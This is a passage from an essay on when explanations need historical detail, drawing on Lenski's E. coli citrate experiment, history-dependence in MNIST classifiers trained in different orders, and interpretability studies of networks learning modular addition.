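To turn this into an explanation of what the flies do, biologists have to add that selection brought the population to the optimum. They do so by falsely assuming that the population is infinite, which removes chance fluctuations, and that offspring inherit their parents' behaviour perfectly. The model contains no generations and no starting copulation time, so the question of whether the start was a cause doesn't arise. Rice requires the model to be accurate about the constraints and trade-offs, and about why we should expect the optimum. In his view, the model often explains better because it omits or distorts the causes.

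Strevens instead treats a false assumption such as infinite population size as a way of saying that chance fluctuations make no difference to the outcome. *Optimality Explanations* describes a related view, on which a model with such assumptions is a "censored causal explanation".

Parker's curve isn't a simple formula, but if we approximate it as f(c) = 1 − e^(−0.0635c), the best time is still 41 minutes. If searching and guarding took 78 minutes instead of 156, the best time would fall to about 33. The length of the search therefore passes Woodward's test, provided that selection has time to act. Rice can fairly say that the model doesn't show the process by which the search time had its effect. But the model identifies something we could change to get a different outcome, and for Woodward and Potochnik that is enough to make it causal.

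The same curve shows where the assumption of an infinite population matters. A male that copulates for 10 minutes fertilizes eggs 40 percent more slowly than one that copulates for 41, so selection against such short times is strong, and chance could hardly maintain them. At 36 minutes the loss is less than half a percent, so chance could have contributed to the gap between 36 and 41, and a model that excludes chance can't show whether it did. Strevens's reading fits the question why flies copulate for roughly 40 minutes and not 10, but the assumption may leave out part of the answer to why they copulate for 36 minutes and not 41.

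### Two explanations of one event

Pendergraft discusses Alan Garfinkel's example of a fox that kills a rabbit. We can explain the rabbit's death by saying which fox caught it, where and when, or by saying that there were a great many foxes. Someone who wants to protect rabbits would learn more from the second explanation, because avoiding that one fox would probably not have saved the rabbit.

Kim Sterelny, a philosopher of biology, calls an explanation like the one about the fox population a robust-process explanation. It shows that the outcome would have occurred across a range of different histories. A causal-sequence explanation is also called an actual-sequence explanation. Robust-process explanations are a somewhat wider class than equilibrium explanations. In Garfinkel's example, the fox and rabbit populations keep rising and falling, so they are not in equilibrium, but the rabbit's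 death was still robust while foxes were plentiful.

Sterelny's distinction builds on work by Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who argued in 1992 that a more detailed explanation is not always better. In a passage Pendergraft quotes, they write that explanations at different levels give "complementary bodies of information on one and the same topic". Which we want depends on our purpose. In 1999, Sober similarly rejected both the claim that lower-level explanations are always better and the claim that they are always worse. Pendergraft agrees that more causal detail is not always an improvement, though he leans toward Strevens's view that generality is the greater virtue.

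Lewis's treatment of contrasts shows how two explanations of one event can answer different questions. He said he once went to Melbourne rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University had invited him. His liking for good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it would equally have been a cause of a trip to any of the other places. In the two-trait population, selection for the rare trait explains why the population ended evenly split rather than with A alone. A's starting share of 10 percent explains why it became more common on the way there rather than less.

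Both answers are true, and neither makes the other unnecessary. They conflict only if someone draws a further conclusion from one of them. For example, a complete record of how one fox caught a rabbit is no evidence that the rabbit would otherwise have lived. Nor can we work out which fox killed it from proof that it would have died anyway. Potochnik adds that when an outcome depends on so many factors that a slight change in any of them would alter it, tracing the actual process may be the only explanation available.

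### What the dispute changes in practice

Most of these philosophers expect an equilibrium explanation to identify what would have to be different for the outcome to be different, whether or not they call the explanation causal. For Pendergraft this is a causal factor, for Woodward a possible intervention, and for Rice a constraint or trade-off that the model represents accurately. All three views require more than a report that every run ended the same way.

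The dispute affects how researchers should treat a simplifying assumption. Neural network theorists often replace gradient descent with gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps. If Strevens is right, using gradient flow in an explanation means claiming that step size makes no difference to the outcome, and researchers can check that claim for each property. It holds for some of the conserved quantities that Kunin and colleagues studied and fails for others.

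An equilibrium explanation also matters to anyone who wants a different result. Suppose a developer wants the two-weight network to output 3 for the input (1, −1). Trying new random seeds won't help as long as weight decay is on and the runs are long. The developer could instead add a training example that pairs this input with an output of 3, or turn off weight decay and choose starting weights that lead to that output.

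## Bacteria and image classifiers given different histories and the same final conditions

For the two-trait population and the two-weight network, a few lines of algebra show which outcome each starting point leads to. Nobody can do that algebra for a living bacterium or an image classifier, so researchers run experiments instead. They give several populations or networks different histories, then put them all under the same final conditions and measure how much of the difference remains. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) calls this a historical difference experiment.

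### From glucose to maltose

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone, so they began almost genetically identical. Every day his laboratory moves one percent of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria compete for a small amount of glucose. By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations. The laboratory freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations, and the frozen cells grow again when thawed.

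In an experiment published in 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues took one clone from each of these populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and founded three new populations from each clone. The 36 new populations then evolved for 1,000 generations in the same medium, with the sugar maltose in place of glucose.

The purpose of having three populations per clone was to separate adaptation, chance and history. Populations founded from the same clone share a past, so they can differ at the end only through chance, mainly in which mutations happened to occur after the move. If the groups of three differ from one another by more than chance would produce, the excess is due to history. Adaptation is the change in the average of all 36 populations. Each final measurement is therefore a sum:

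final value = overall average + effect of the clone's past + effect of chance

Some invented numbers for two clones, X and Y, show how the separation works:

| Trait and clone | Value at the move | Final values of the three populations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness, X | 0.70 | 1.20, 1.22, 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Fitness, Y | 1.10 | 1.21, 1.23, 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Cell size, X | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 | 0.52 |
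| Cell size, Y | 0.80 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.80 |

Populations from the same clone differ with a standard deviation of 0.02, so two averages of three populations would typically differ by about 0.016 by chance alone. The fitness averages differ by 0.01, so chance can account for the whole difference, even though the clones started 0.4 apart. The cell-size averages differ by 0.28, far more than chance would produce.

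The real results followed this pattern, though less starkly. The twelve clones varied greatly in fitness when first grown on maltose, because their adaptations to glucose affected growth on the new sugar differently. Blount and colleagues report that the clones' descendants had rapidly converged in fitness after 1,000 generations. Travisano and colleagues found that history and chance had a stronger influence on cell size than on fitness, and the two traits are only weakly correlated.

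Fitness converged partly because selection acts on it directly, and partly because it combines the effects of all the mutations, so many different sets of mutations can produce the same growth rate. The experiment's website, The LTEE, notes that fitness "integrates, rather than atomizes, the underlying changes". In the glucose populations, mutations accumulated in many of the same genes, but the exact DNA change was rarely the same. All twelve populations also evolved larger cells than their ancestor had, so even cell size is repeatable when described coarsely enough.

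### How often selection erases the past

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments, 14 of them historical difference experiments. Populations were usually most similar in fitness, less similar in other traits and least similar in their genes. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that the viruses' history affected their genotypes but not their phenotypes. In a study of 230 yeast strains, later adaptation tended to erase the effects of earlier history.

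But fitness doesn't always converge. Two closely related genotypes of a virus that infects bacteria differed markedly in how much further they could adapt. Smith, Smith and colleagues found in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* that both recent and much older history affected fitness. According to Blount and colleagues, selection is less able to make populations converge the longer they have been apart and the more their earlier environments differed.

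Similar experiments have occurred in nature, but without replicates. *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico have separately evolved the same set of types, including a short-legged one that lives on twigs and a longer-legged one that lives on trunks and the ground. No species lives on more than one of the four islands. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both find grubs in dead wood and dig them out, but they use different tools because primates have no beaks and birds have no fingers. The lizards had a recent common ancestor, while the lineages of the lemur and the woodpecker had been separate for hundreds of millions of years.

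### One population in twelve learns to eat citrate

The glucose medium in Lenski's experiment also contains a large amount of citrate, which helps keep iron in solution. *E. coli* can't take in citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to help define the species. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations could eat citrate, although each had gone through billions of mutations. Then one gained the ability. The earliest citrate users that researchers have found were in the sample frozen at generation 31,500, where they made up about half a percent of the cells. After generation 33,000, they grew so well that the population became several times larger.

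The ability may have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it may have required earlier mutations that had accumulated only in this population. The frozen samples made it possible to test these explanations. If the mutation was merely rare, clones from any generation should be equally likely to evolve the ability again. If earlier mutations were needed, clones from later generations should evolve it more often.

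Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski published three such sets of replays in 2008. In one, 72 populations founded from thawed clones evolved for about 3,700 generations under the original conditions. In the other two, the researchers spread dense cultures on plates with citrate as the only food and waited 59 or 45 days for colonies to appear. The largest set tested about 40 trillion cells. The table shows how many populations or cultures produced citrate users, by the generation of the clone they came from.

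| Clone taken from generation | Evolving populations | Plates, 59 days | Plates, 45 days | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 | 0 of 852 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 150 | 4 of 1,200 | 4 of 1,380 |
| 30,500 to 32,500 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 150 | 4 of 800 | 13 of 980 |

No clone from before generation 20,000 produced a citrate user. The trend toward later clones was statistically clear in the two smaller sets (p = 0.0085 and 0.0007) and weaker in the largest (p = 0.08), partly because one clone from generation 20,000 produced citrate users twice. Combining all three sets gives p < 0.0001. The researchers concluded that at least one enabling mutation had arisen by generation 20,000.

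They also tested whether the later clones simply mutated more at every gene by measuring how often the bacteria regained the ability to use the sugar arabinose. The ancestor and the later clones did so at the same rate, about 2.3 times per 10 billion cells. For citrate, seven clones that had already succeeded in a replay gave a rate of about 0.66 per trillion. The ancestor produced no citrate users in 8.4 trillion cells, which puts its rate below about 0.36 per trillion. The enabling mutations therefore made citrate use more likely to evolve without raising the general mutation rate.

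Genome sequencing later identified the final step. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it normally switches that gene on only when oxygen is absent. In the citrate users, a duplication of a stretch of DNA had put a copy of the gene next to a switch that works when oxygen is present. The first citrate users grew poorly on citrate, and extra copies of the new arrangement then improved their growth.

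The earlier history contributed more than a higher mutation rate. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, studied why the ability to use citrate took so long to evolve. They found that it would have been slightly beneficial even in the ancestor. In the early generations, however, strongly beneficial mutations for growth on glucose were sweeping through the population, and a rare, weak citrate user could not have competed. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful. Blount and colleagues describe how further mutations between generations 10,000 and 29,000, some of which seem to have been adaptations to the by-product acetate, made it slightly beneficial again. By then the strong sweeps had ended, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

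Critics have questioned how much the ability to use citrate depends on history. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) selected directly for growth on citrate in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* and obtained citrate users quickly. Ordinary *E. coli* can therefore evolve the ability when the conditions favour it strongly enough. This doesn't explain why only one of Lenski's populations has it, though, because his medium favours growth on glucose first. Minnich and Hovde (2025) themselves note in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that no further citrate users arose in Lenski's experiment in another 20 years. The dependence on history holds for *E. coli* in this medium with these daily transfers, but it may not hold elsewhere.

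Replays can also show that an outcome was more predictable than it looked. In another of the twelve populations, one lineage eventually displaced another that had been fitter early on, which would look like chance to anyone comparing only their early fitness. When Woods and colleagues restarted evolution from four frozen clones, the eventual winners prevailed because they were more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations.

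### Why the citrate case needs a causal sequence

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould made replays famous as a thought experiment in *Wonderful Life* (1989), where he argued that if we could rewind the tape of life and let it run again, we would get a very different living world. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher John Beatty (2006) found two ideas in Gould's argument: unpredictability, which means that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and causal dependence, which means that different starting points lead to different outcomes. A marble at the bottom of a bowl has neither property, and its position "carries no trace of its past". Whales, like fish, have no legs, but they still carry a trace of their four-legged ancestors in the small remnants of a pelvis.

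Beatty combines the two ideas by calling a sequence historically contingent when its earlier states are necessary for the outcome, or nearly so, but don't guarantee it. The citrate replays fit both parts of this definition. None of the 852 cultures from clones before generation 20,000 succeeded, so under these conditions the enabling mutations were close to necessary. They were far from sufficient, since only 13 of the 980 cultures from the latest clones succeeded.

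Selection for fast growth on glucose explains why all twelve populations became much fitter, and this equilibrium explanation doesn't require knowing the order of their mutations. It can't explain why only one population eats citrate, because all twelve had the same ancestor and the same medium. To explain that, we have to describe what happened in that population: the enabling mutations, the end of the strong sweeps, the duplication and the later improvements.

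The order of these events matters too. A duplication at generation 5,000 would probably have disappeared among the faster glucose eaters. Order does not matter in this way for cell size on maltose. A population's final cell size depends partly on the clone that founded it, but once we know the state of that clone, the order in which it acquired its mutations on glucose adds nothing to the explanation. Marc Ereshefsky and Derek Turner draw a similar distinction in *Historicity and Explanation*. They object that Beatty and his colleague Eric Desjardins count any dependence on an initial condition as historical. On that standard, they argue, copper dissolving in sulfuric acid would have a historical explanation, since the copper might never have been put in the acid.

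Ereshefsky and Turner say that a historical explanation follows one continuing subject, such as a lineage, through an ordered series of changes toward the outcome. The citrate eaters' lineage fits this description. They add that we often recognize the direction of such a series only afterward. Someone who sequenced the population at generation 20,000 would have found mutations but had no reason to call any of them an enabling mutation for citrate use.

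Ereshefsky and Turner also disagree with Beatty about determinism. He and his co-authors wrote that "history only really matters in an indeterministic world". Their argument is that if the laws of nature and the exact starting state fixed everything, we could in principle calculate the outcome and would need no story. Ereshefsky and Turner reply that people in a deterministic world would still lack most of the information, so they would still need a story. Neural networks support this reply, because a training run with a fixed seed can be completely deterministic and still have a result that depends heavily on what the network learned before.

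### Image classifiers that learned in opposite orders

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested such a dependence with small image classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, with ten passes through the training images for each half, and the other learned the halves in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

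Without this common phase, the comparison would be uninformative, because a network that trains only on 5 to 9 tends to forget 0 to 4 and the two networks would differ simply in what they had seen last. Mutlu also resets the optimizer before the common phase. This deletes its momentum, a running average of past gradients, so only the weights retain any effect of the earlier training.

To compare the networks internally, Mutlu uses centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Researchers feed the same images to both networks and record the activity of every unit in a layer. CKA measures whether pairs of images that look alike to the layer in one network also look alike to it in the other. Let X and Y be tables of activity, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average. Then

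CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it doesn't change if we reorder the units or multiply all the activity by a constant. For layers with a single unit each, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units. Mutlu calculates it from 2,000 test images for two layers, the second of the network's two convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of the image, and the layer of 128 units after it. The difference score is

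score = 1 − (CKA of the convolutional layer + CKA of the 128-unit layer) / 2

Mutlu counted a pair as matched in behaviour at the first checkpoint where both networks were at least 97 percent accurate and their accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Within 10,000 training steps, 16 of the 20 pairs met this standard. Their scores averaged 0.139 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212. In the single-unit case, a score of 0.139 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.93, so the networks were internally similar but clearly not identical.

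| Comparison | Pairs | Difference score | Images on which the pair disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs, first matching checkpoint | 16 | 0.139 | 3.06% |
| All pairs after 10,000 common steps | 20 | 0.153 | 2.74% |
| After 50,000 common steps | 5 | 0.190 | 2.93% |
| Upright and rotated digits, first matching checkpoint | 5 | 0.162 | 3.17% |

Extending training to 50,000 steps took the networks through the common images about 128 times, and the difference didn't fade. The average score for the five pairs rose from 0.153 at 10,000 steps to 0.190, but one pair's score fell, and Mutlu does not claim that the score generally rises.

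The experiment with rotated digits tested whether the effect came from splitting the digits into two groups. One network learned upright digits and then the same digits turned by 90 degrees, while its partner learned the rotated digits first. All ten digits appeared in every phase, and the difference was about as large as before.

Networks that match in accuracy can still behave differently. After 10,000 steps, the networks with the two histories had average error rates of 1.40 and 1.52 percent, which add up to 2.91 percent. When two networks disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong, so the pairs could have disagreed on at most 2.91 percent of the images. They disagreed on 2.74 percent. Assuming both figures come from the same test images, the paired networks made almost entirely different mistakes.

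### What the networks kept and what helped them lose it

A difference in internal activity could mean that one network had lost information about the digits. To test this, Mutlu froze all 20 pairs after 10,000 steps and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the activity of each network's 128-unit layer. With 500 labelled examples of each digit, the probes for the two histories differed in accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points on average. The difference was about 1 point with 25 examples and 0.58 points with 50, in favour of the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first. The information was still present after both histories, but after one of them it may have been in a form that is slightly easier to learn from few examples.

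Mutlu also tested a possible reason for the persistence. The units in these networks use a function called ReLU, which outputs zero whenever a unit's input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for an image passes back no gradient, so that image can't change the unit's incoming weights. If early training leaves some units outputting zero for most images, later training can do little to change them. A variant called LeakyReLU outputs one percent of a negative input instead of zero, so it always passes back some gradient.

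LeakyReLU was unstable at the original learning rate, so Mutlu ran both versions at a lower one. After 10,000 common steps the scores were nearly equal, at 0.130 for ReLU and 0.131 for LeakyReLU. After 50,000 they were 0.155 and 0.115, and the share of images on which a pair disagreed was 2.56 percent with ReLU and 1.44 percent with LeakyReLU. The score was lower with LeakyReLU in all five pairs, but with so few pairs this is suggestive at best. The rank test Mutlu used gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value it can give for five pairs.

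The trace of the task order may also have persisted because Mutlu's networks all trained without weight decay. Decay erased the effect of the starting point in the two-weight network, but the experiment did not test whether a modest amount would remove the trace. Most large models train with weight decay, so the result may not apply to them.

### How different are two ordinary networks?

A score of 0.139 is hard to interpret without knowing what two networks with the same history would score. Mutlu reports no such comparison, and other work suggests that score would be well above zero. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained networks from different random starting weights on small photographs. Using a related measure, they found large differences in the later layers even among networks that had learned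 the task well.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA to compare networks, partly because it can match corresponding layers in networks with different starting weights. These networks share mainly the strongest patterns in their activity. CKA is also insensitive to a good deal of change. Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted components of activity from a layer of a language model, weakest first. They had to delete almost all of them before CKA showed a larger difference between the damaged layer and the original than between the original and the same layer in a model trained from another seed.

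The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) compared image networks trained to estimate different things, such as an object's distance or its position. In the early and middle layers, the representations of most networks trained on different tasks were not much further apart than those of networks trained on the same task with different seeds. Without the same-task comparison, a reader would have attributed the differences to the tasks, though they mostly come from the random start.

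If two of Mutlu's networks with different starting weights but the same phase order would score 0.30, then the shared starting weights would have kept each pair fairly close despite the opposite orders. If they would score 0.05, the order of training would matter more than the starting weights.

Travisano used three populations from each clone, which showed how far apart chance alone could drive them. Mutlu has only one network for each history and set of starting weights, so the score can't separate the effect of task order from the effect of any small disturbance. A similar comparison would need replicate networks that start from the same weights and learn the halves in the same order, but with the images shuffled differently in the early phases. If these replicates also ended about 0.14 apart, the result would still show that networks keep traces of their earlier training, but the order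 of the digits would have no special role in it.

The experiment is also small, with one simple dataset, a compact network, and five pairs each for the extension and both controls. It shows that a trace of history can survive a long period of identical training, but how large that trace would be in a modern language model is an open question.

### Which properties lose their history

Fitness on maltose and accuracy on digits both converged, and the final conditions acted directly on both. Whatever their history, slow-growing populations leave fewer descendants and inaccurate networks get large gradients. The final conditions constrain cell size and internal activity less, because cells of different sizes can grow equally fast on maltose, and the probes showed that networks can arrange the same information about digits in different ways.

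However, a strong advantage isn't enough to make an outcome independent of history. Eating citrate was hugely beneficial in Lenski's medium, yet eleven populations went tens of thousands of generations without evolving the ability. Selection can favour only variants that already exist, and the early steps toward eating citrate brought little or no benefit. Gradient descent has a similar limitation, since a much better solution elsewhere doesn't affect training if nothing close to the current weights leads toward it.

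So the pressure has to act throughout the process, not only at the end. Decay does this in the two-weight network from every starting point, because each step shrinks the remaining difference. Lenski's medium did not put this kind of steady pressure on the bacteria to use citrate. A medium in which citrate is the main food comes much closer, which is why Van Hofwegen and colleagues saw the ability evolve so quickly. Their result and Lenski's are compatible once each explanation specifies the conditions.

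How much history an explanation needs also depends on where it begins. If we explain only Mutlu's common phase, we start from the weights at its first step, which already contain everything that the order of the digits contributed. We could then explain the final difference by the difference in those weights, without mentioning the digits. We need the order to explain why those weights differed, since both networks began the experiment with the same weights.

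## Networks that learn modular addition

Researchers have worked out most of the computation in networks that learn modular addition, so they can check directly which parts recur across training runs. Mutlu could compare the digit classifiers only with a similarity score, because nobody knows in detail how they recognize a digit.

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduce it with a clock, whose modulus is 12. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. Many of the experiments use a modulus of 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers to add. The network receives the two numbers as unrelated symbols, with no indication that 8 comes after 7, and scores each of the 59 possible answers. Its answer is the one with the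 highest score.

Researchers usually train networks on some of the sums and test them on the rest. Many networks first memorize the training sums, then much later, and rather suddenly, start getting the others right. This delayed success is called grokking.

### Adding angles

Each hour on a clock face spans 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, where the 1 is.

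With a modulus of 59, one step around the circle is 360°/59, or about 6.1°. On a circle of frequency k, consecutive numbers are k steps apart, so the number t is k × t steps around. With frequency 3, for example, 50 is at 195.3° and 21 is at 24.4°, after subtracting full turns. These angles add up to 219.7°, which is the position of 12, the correct answer, since 50 + 21 = 71 = 59 + 12.

One circle is not enough in practice, because it barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. On the circle of frequency 3, the number 32 is only 6.1° away from the right answer, 12. If the score of an answer is the cosine of its distance from the summed angle, 12 scores 1 and 32 scores 0.994. Circles of other frequencies have different neighbours, so adding up the scores widens the gap between the right answer and the others. The table adds the scores for frequencies 3, 15 and 17, which Zhong and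 colleagues found in one of their networks.

| Possible answer to 50 + 21 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 15 | Frequency 17 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 32 | 0.994 | 0.862 | 0.080 | 1.94 |
| 16 | 0.289 | 0.994 | 0.575 | 1.86 |
| 19 | −0.618 | 0.185 | 0.994 | 0.56 |

Each wrong answer in the table is close to 12 on one circle, but none is close on all three, and no wrong answer scores above 1.94. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that trained networks depend on combining circles. A network with only one of its circles could not do the task. With two, its loss was still high, and with three, its loss was close to zero.

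### Clock and Pizza

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small trained transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and found that it added angles in this way. It represented each number by the cosine and sine of its angle on each of several circles, then combined the two inputs using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for the sine. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock. It requires multiplying a quantity from one input by a quantity from the other. A transformer can do this with attention, the component that controls how strongly its inputs influence one another.

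Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks with the attention fixed at a constant, so that it could only add the two points. These networks also learned the task, using a method the researchers named the Pizza. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is on the line through the centre at 15°, and so is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1, such as 6 and 7. Each answer has its own line, so the midpoint is enough to identify the answer.

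The method fails for pairs on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With a modulus of 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still get weak scores. If w is 360° × k/59, the score that a circle gives to answer c for inputs a and b is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

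Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite, and other circles then have to make up for it.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one of the constant-attention networks, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. With only one circle left, the network got 33 percent of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. In a comparable network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on this difference.

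Zhong and colleagues also varied attention strength and network width (the number of units in a layer) and saw sharp transitions between the two methods. Small changes to the initial weights could lead to a different method. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza method in parallel, and others arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves. These results are evidence against the hypothesis that networks trained on the same task converge on the same solution.

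### Approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that these methods are all versions of one abstract algorithm. They named it after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it must be one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

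A circle can produce cosets too. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, each number is 60° from the one before, so the circle has only six positions, and numbers with the same remainder after division by 6 share a position. With modulus 67 and the same frequency, no two numbers share a position, because 67 is prime, but numbers that differ by 6 are only 5.4° apart. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such neighbours, for example 0, 6, 12 and 18, an approximate coset. A ReLU unit, which ignores negative inputs, can respond to the half of the circle around a given number, and that half is an approximate coset of 33 numbers. Each frequency narrows the answer to a neighbourhood on its own circle, and the correct answer is the number in all of these neighbourhoods.

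McCracken and colleagues proved that this takes few frequencies. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random for a modulus of n, and scores answers as in the table above. With a probability of at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δ × m, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a margin of a tenth of m and a probability of 90 percent, five frequencies are enough when the modulus is 59, and eleven are needed when it is 59,000. The number grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

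To test the theory, McCracken and colleagues trained networks with and without attention, with one to four layers, across many seeds, training settings and moduli. In networks without attention, they could replace every unit in every layer with fitted sine waves and keep 100 percent accuracy. Deeper transformers needed a second type of wave in their later layers that depends directly on a + b. The number of frequencies rose roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether or not the modulus was prime. The exceptions were units in narrow networks, which often had a weaker second frequency, and a few networks at the edge of the tested settings, which solved the task with one frequency.

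The logarithmic rule holds only for networks that have several layers or learn an embedding, or representation, of each number. A network with one hidden layer and a fixed input for each number learns all 29 frequencies that exist for a modulus of 59. Adding a trainable embedding reduces this to between three and seven. McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

### The same disc in both networks

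The abstract algorithm could be a correct description even if Clock and Pizza were different ways of carrying it out. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that networks with ordinary and constant attention form the same representation.

They studied all the units of one frequency together instead of one at a time. In the first layer after the attention, a typical unit receives

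cos(A + φ) + cos(B + ψ)

where A and B are the angles of the two inputs, and φ and ψ are fixed shifts that differ from unit to unit. If φ = ψ in every unit, this equals cos φ (cos A + cos B) − sin φ (sin A + sin B). Every unit then depends only on the sum of the two points, which is twice their midpoint. The possible sums fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If the two shifts are independent, the units keep the two angles separate, and the representation is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A pure Clock would retain only the total angle, which gives a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that a circle cannot arise from units of this kind.

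They then examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a Clock and one as a Pizza. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation in the units that share a frequency, and the points formed a disc. Comparisons across hundreds of these groups of units, called circuits, supported the same conclusion. The torus also occurs in networks without attention that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together.

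Clock and Pizza networks therefore seem to share more than an abstract template, although they scored differently on the tests that Zhong and colleagues designed. The agreement is also limited to certain architectures, since a torus and a disc are different shapes. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues can say that all their networks use the same class of shapes only because that class includes both.

### Why circles, and why these circles?

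Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, give an equilibrium explanation of the circles. With modular addition, the 97 possible answers form a circle in two dimensions, whereas theory predicts that a classifier will spread them as far apart as possible over 96 dimensions. According to Tan and colleagues, the 96-dimensional arrangement lowers the loss only by a limited amount, while the circle needs much less weight, and the difference in weight grows with the number of answers. Unless it is very weak, weight decay therefore favours the circle. Once the output weights lie in a plane, equal spacing around a circle gives the lowest loss, and the embeddings follow because every gradient that reaches them lies in the same plane.

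The argument about spacing assumes the plane and covers only one circle, whereas most networks with trainable embeddings use several. It still identifies a cause we could change, weight decay. It leaves out the initial weights and couldn't explain why one network uses frequencies 3, 15 and 17 while another uses a different set.

When the modulus is prime, the task alone can't explain why a network learns some frequencies rather than others. If we multiply every number by 2, modulo 59, the sum 50 + 21 = 12 becomes 41 + 42 = 24, which is also correct. The task is unchanged, but what was frequency 6 is now frequency 3. We can turn any frequency into any other in this way, so the task can't favour one of them. A random selection of training sums may favour some frequencies slightly, but that selection is itself a chance feature of the run. With the composite modulus 66, however, McCracken and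 colleagues found that every architecture tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets, and the task does explain this preference.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) describe an earlier theorem showing that, in certain wide networks with one hidden layer, the solution with the widest margin between right and wrong answers uses every frequency. They point out that the theorem describes the final solution and not when it forms. A run can be far from that solution even if its loss has nearly stopped changing. In 20 of their own runs, accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90 percent while the training loss varied by less than 8 percent.

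### Competition between frequencies

Ding and colleagues studied which frequencies end up in a network by training networks on addition modulo 59, with trainable embeddings and strong weight decay. The random initial embeddings contained a little of all 29 frequencies. By the end of training, all but three to five had shrunk almost to zero. Embeddings with more dimensions kept more frequencies. Ding and colleagues compare the frequencies to species competing for limited resources.

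A frequency's initial signal, meaning how strongly it is present in the initial embedding, is the best single predictor of its survival that the researchers report. They trained 50 networks from each of 10 initial embeddings, varying the other initial weights and the selection of training sums. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and the share of runs in which it survived was 0.85.

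They also changed the initial signal of one frequency. When they made it much stronger than the rest, that frequency survived in nearly every run, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. By Woodward's test, the initial signal is therefore a cause of survival. In another experiment, they gave two frequencies a large signal and reduced all the others almost to nothing. The strongest always survived, but sometimes one of the weakened frequencies grew during training and survived instead of the second strongest.

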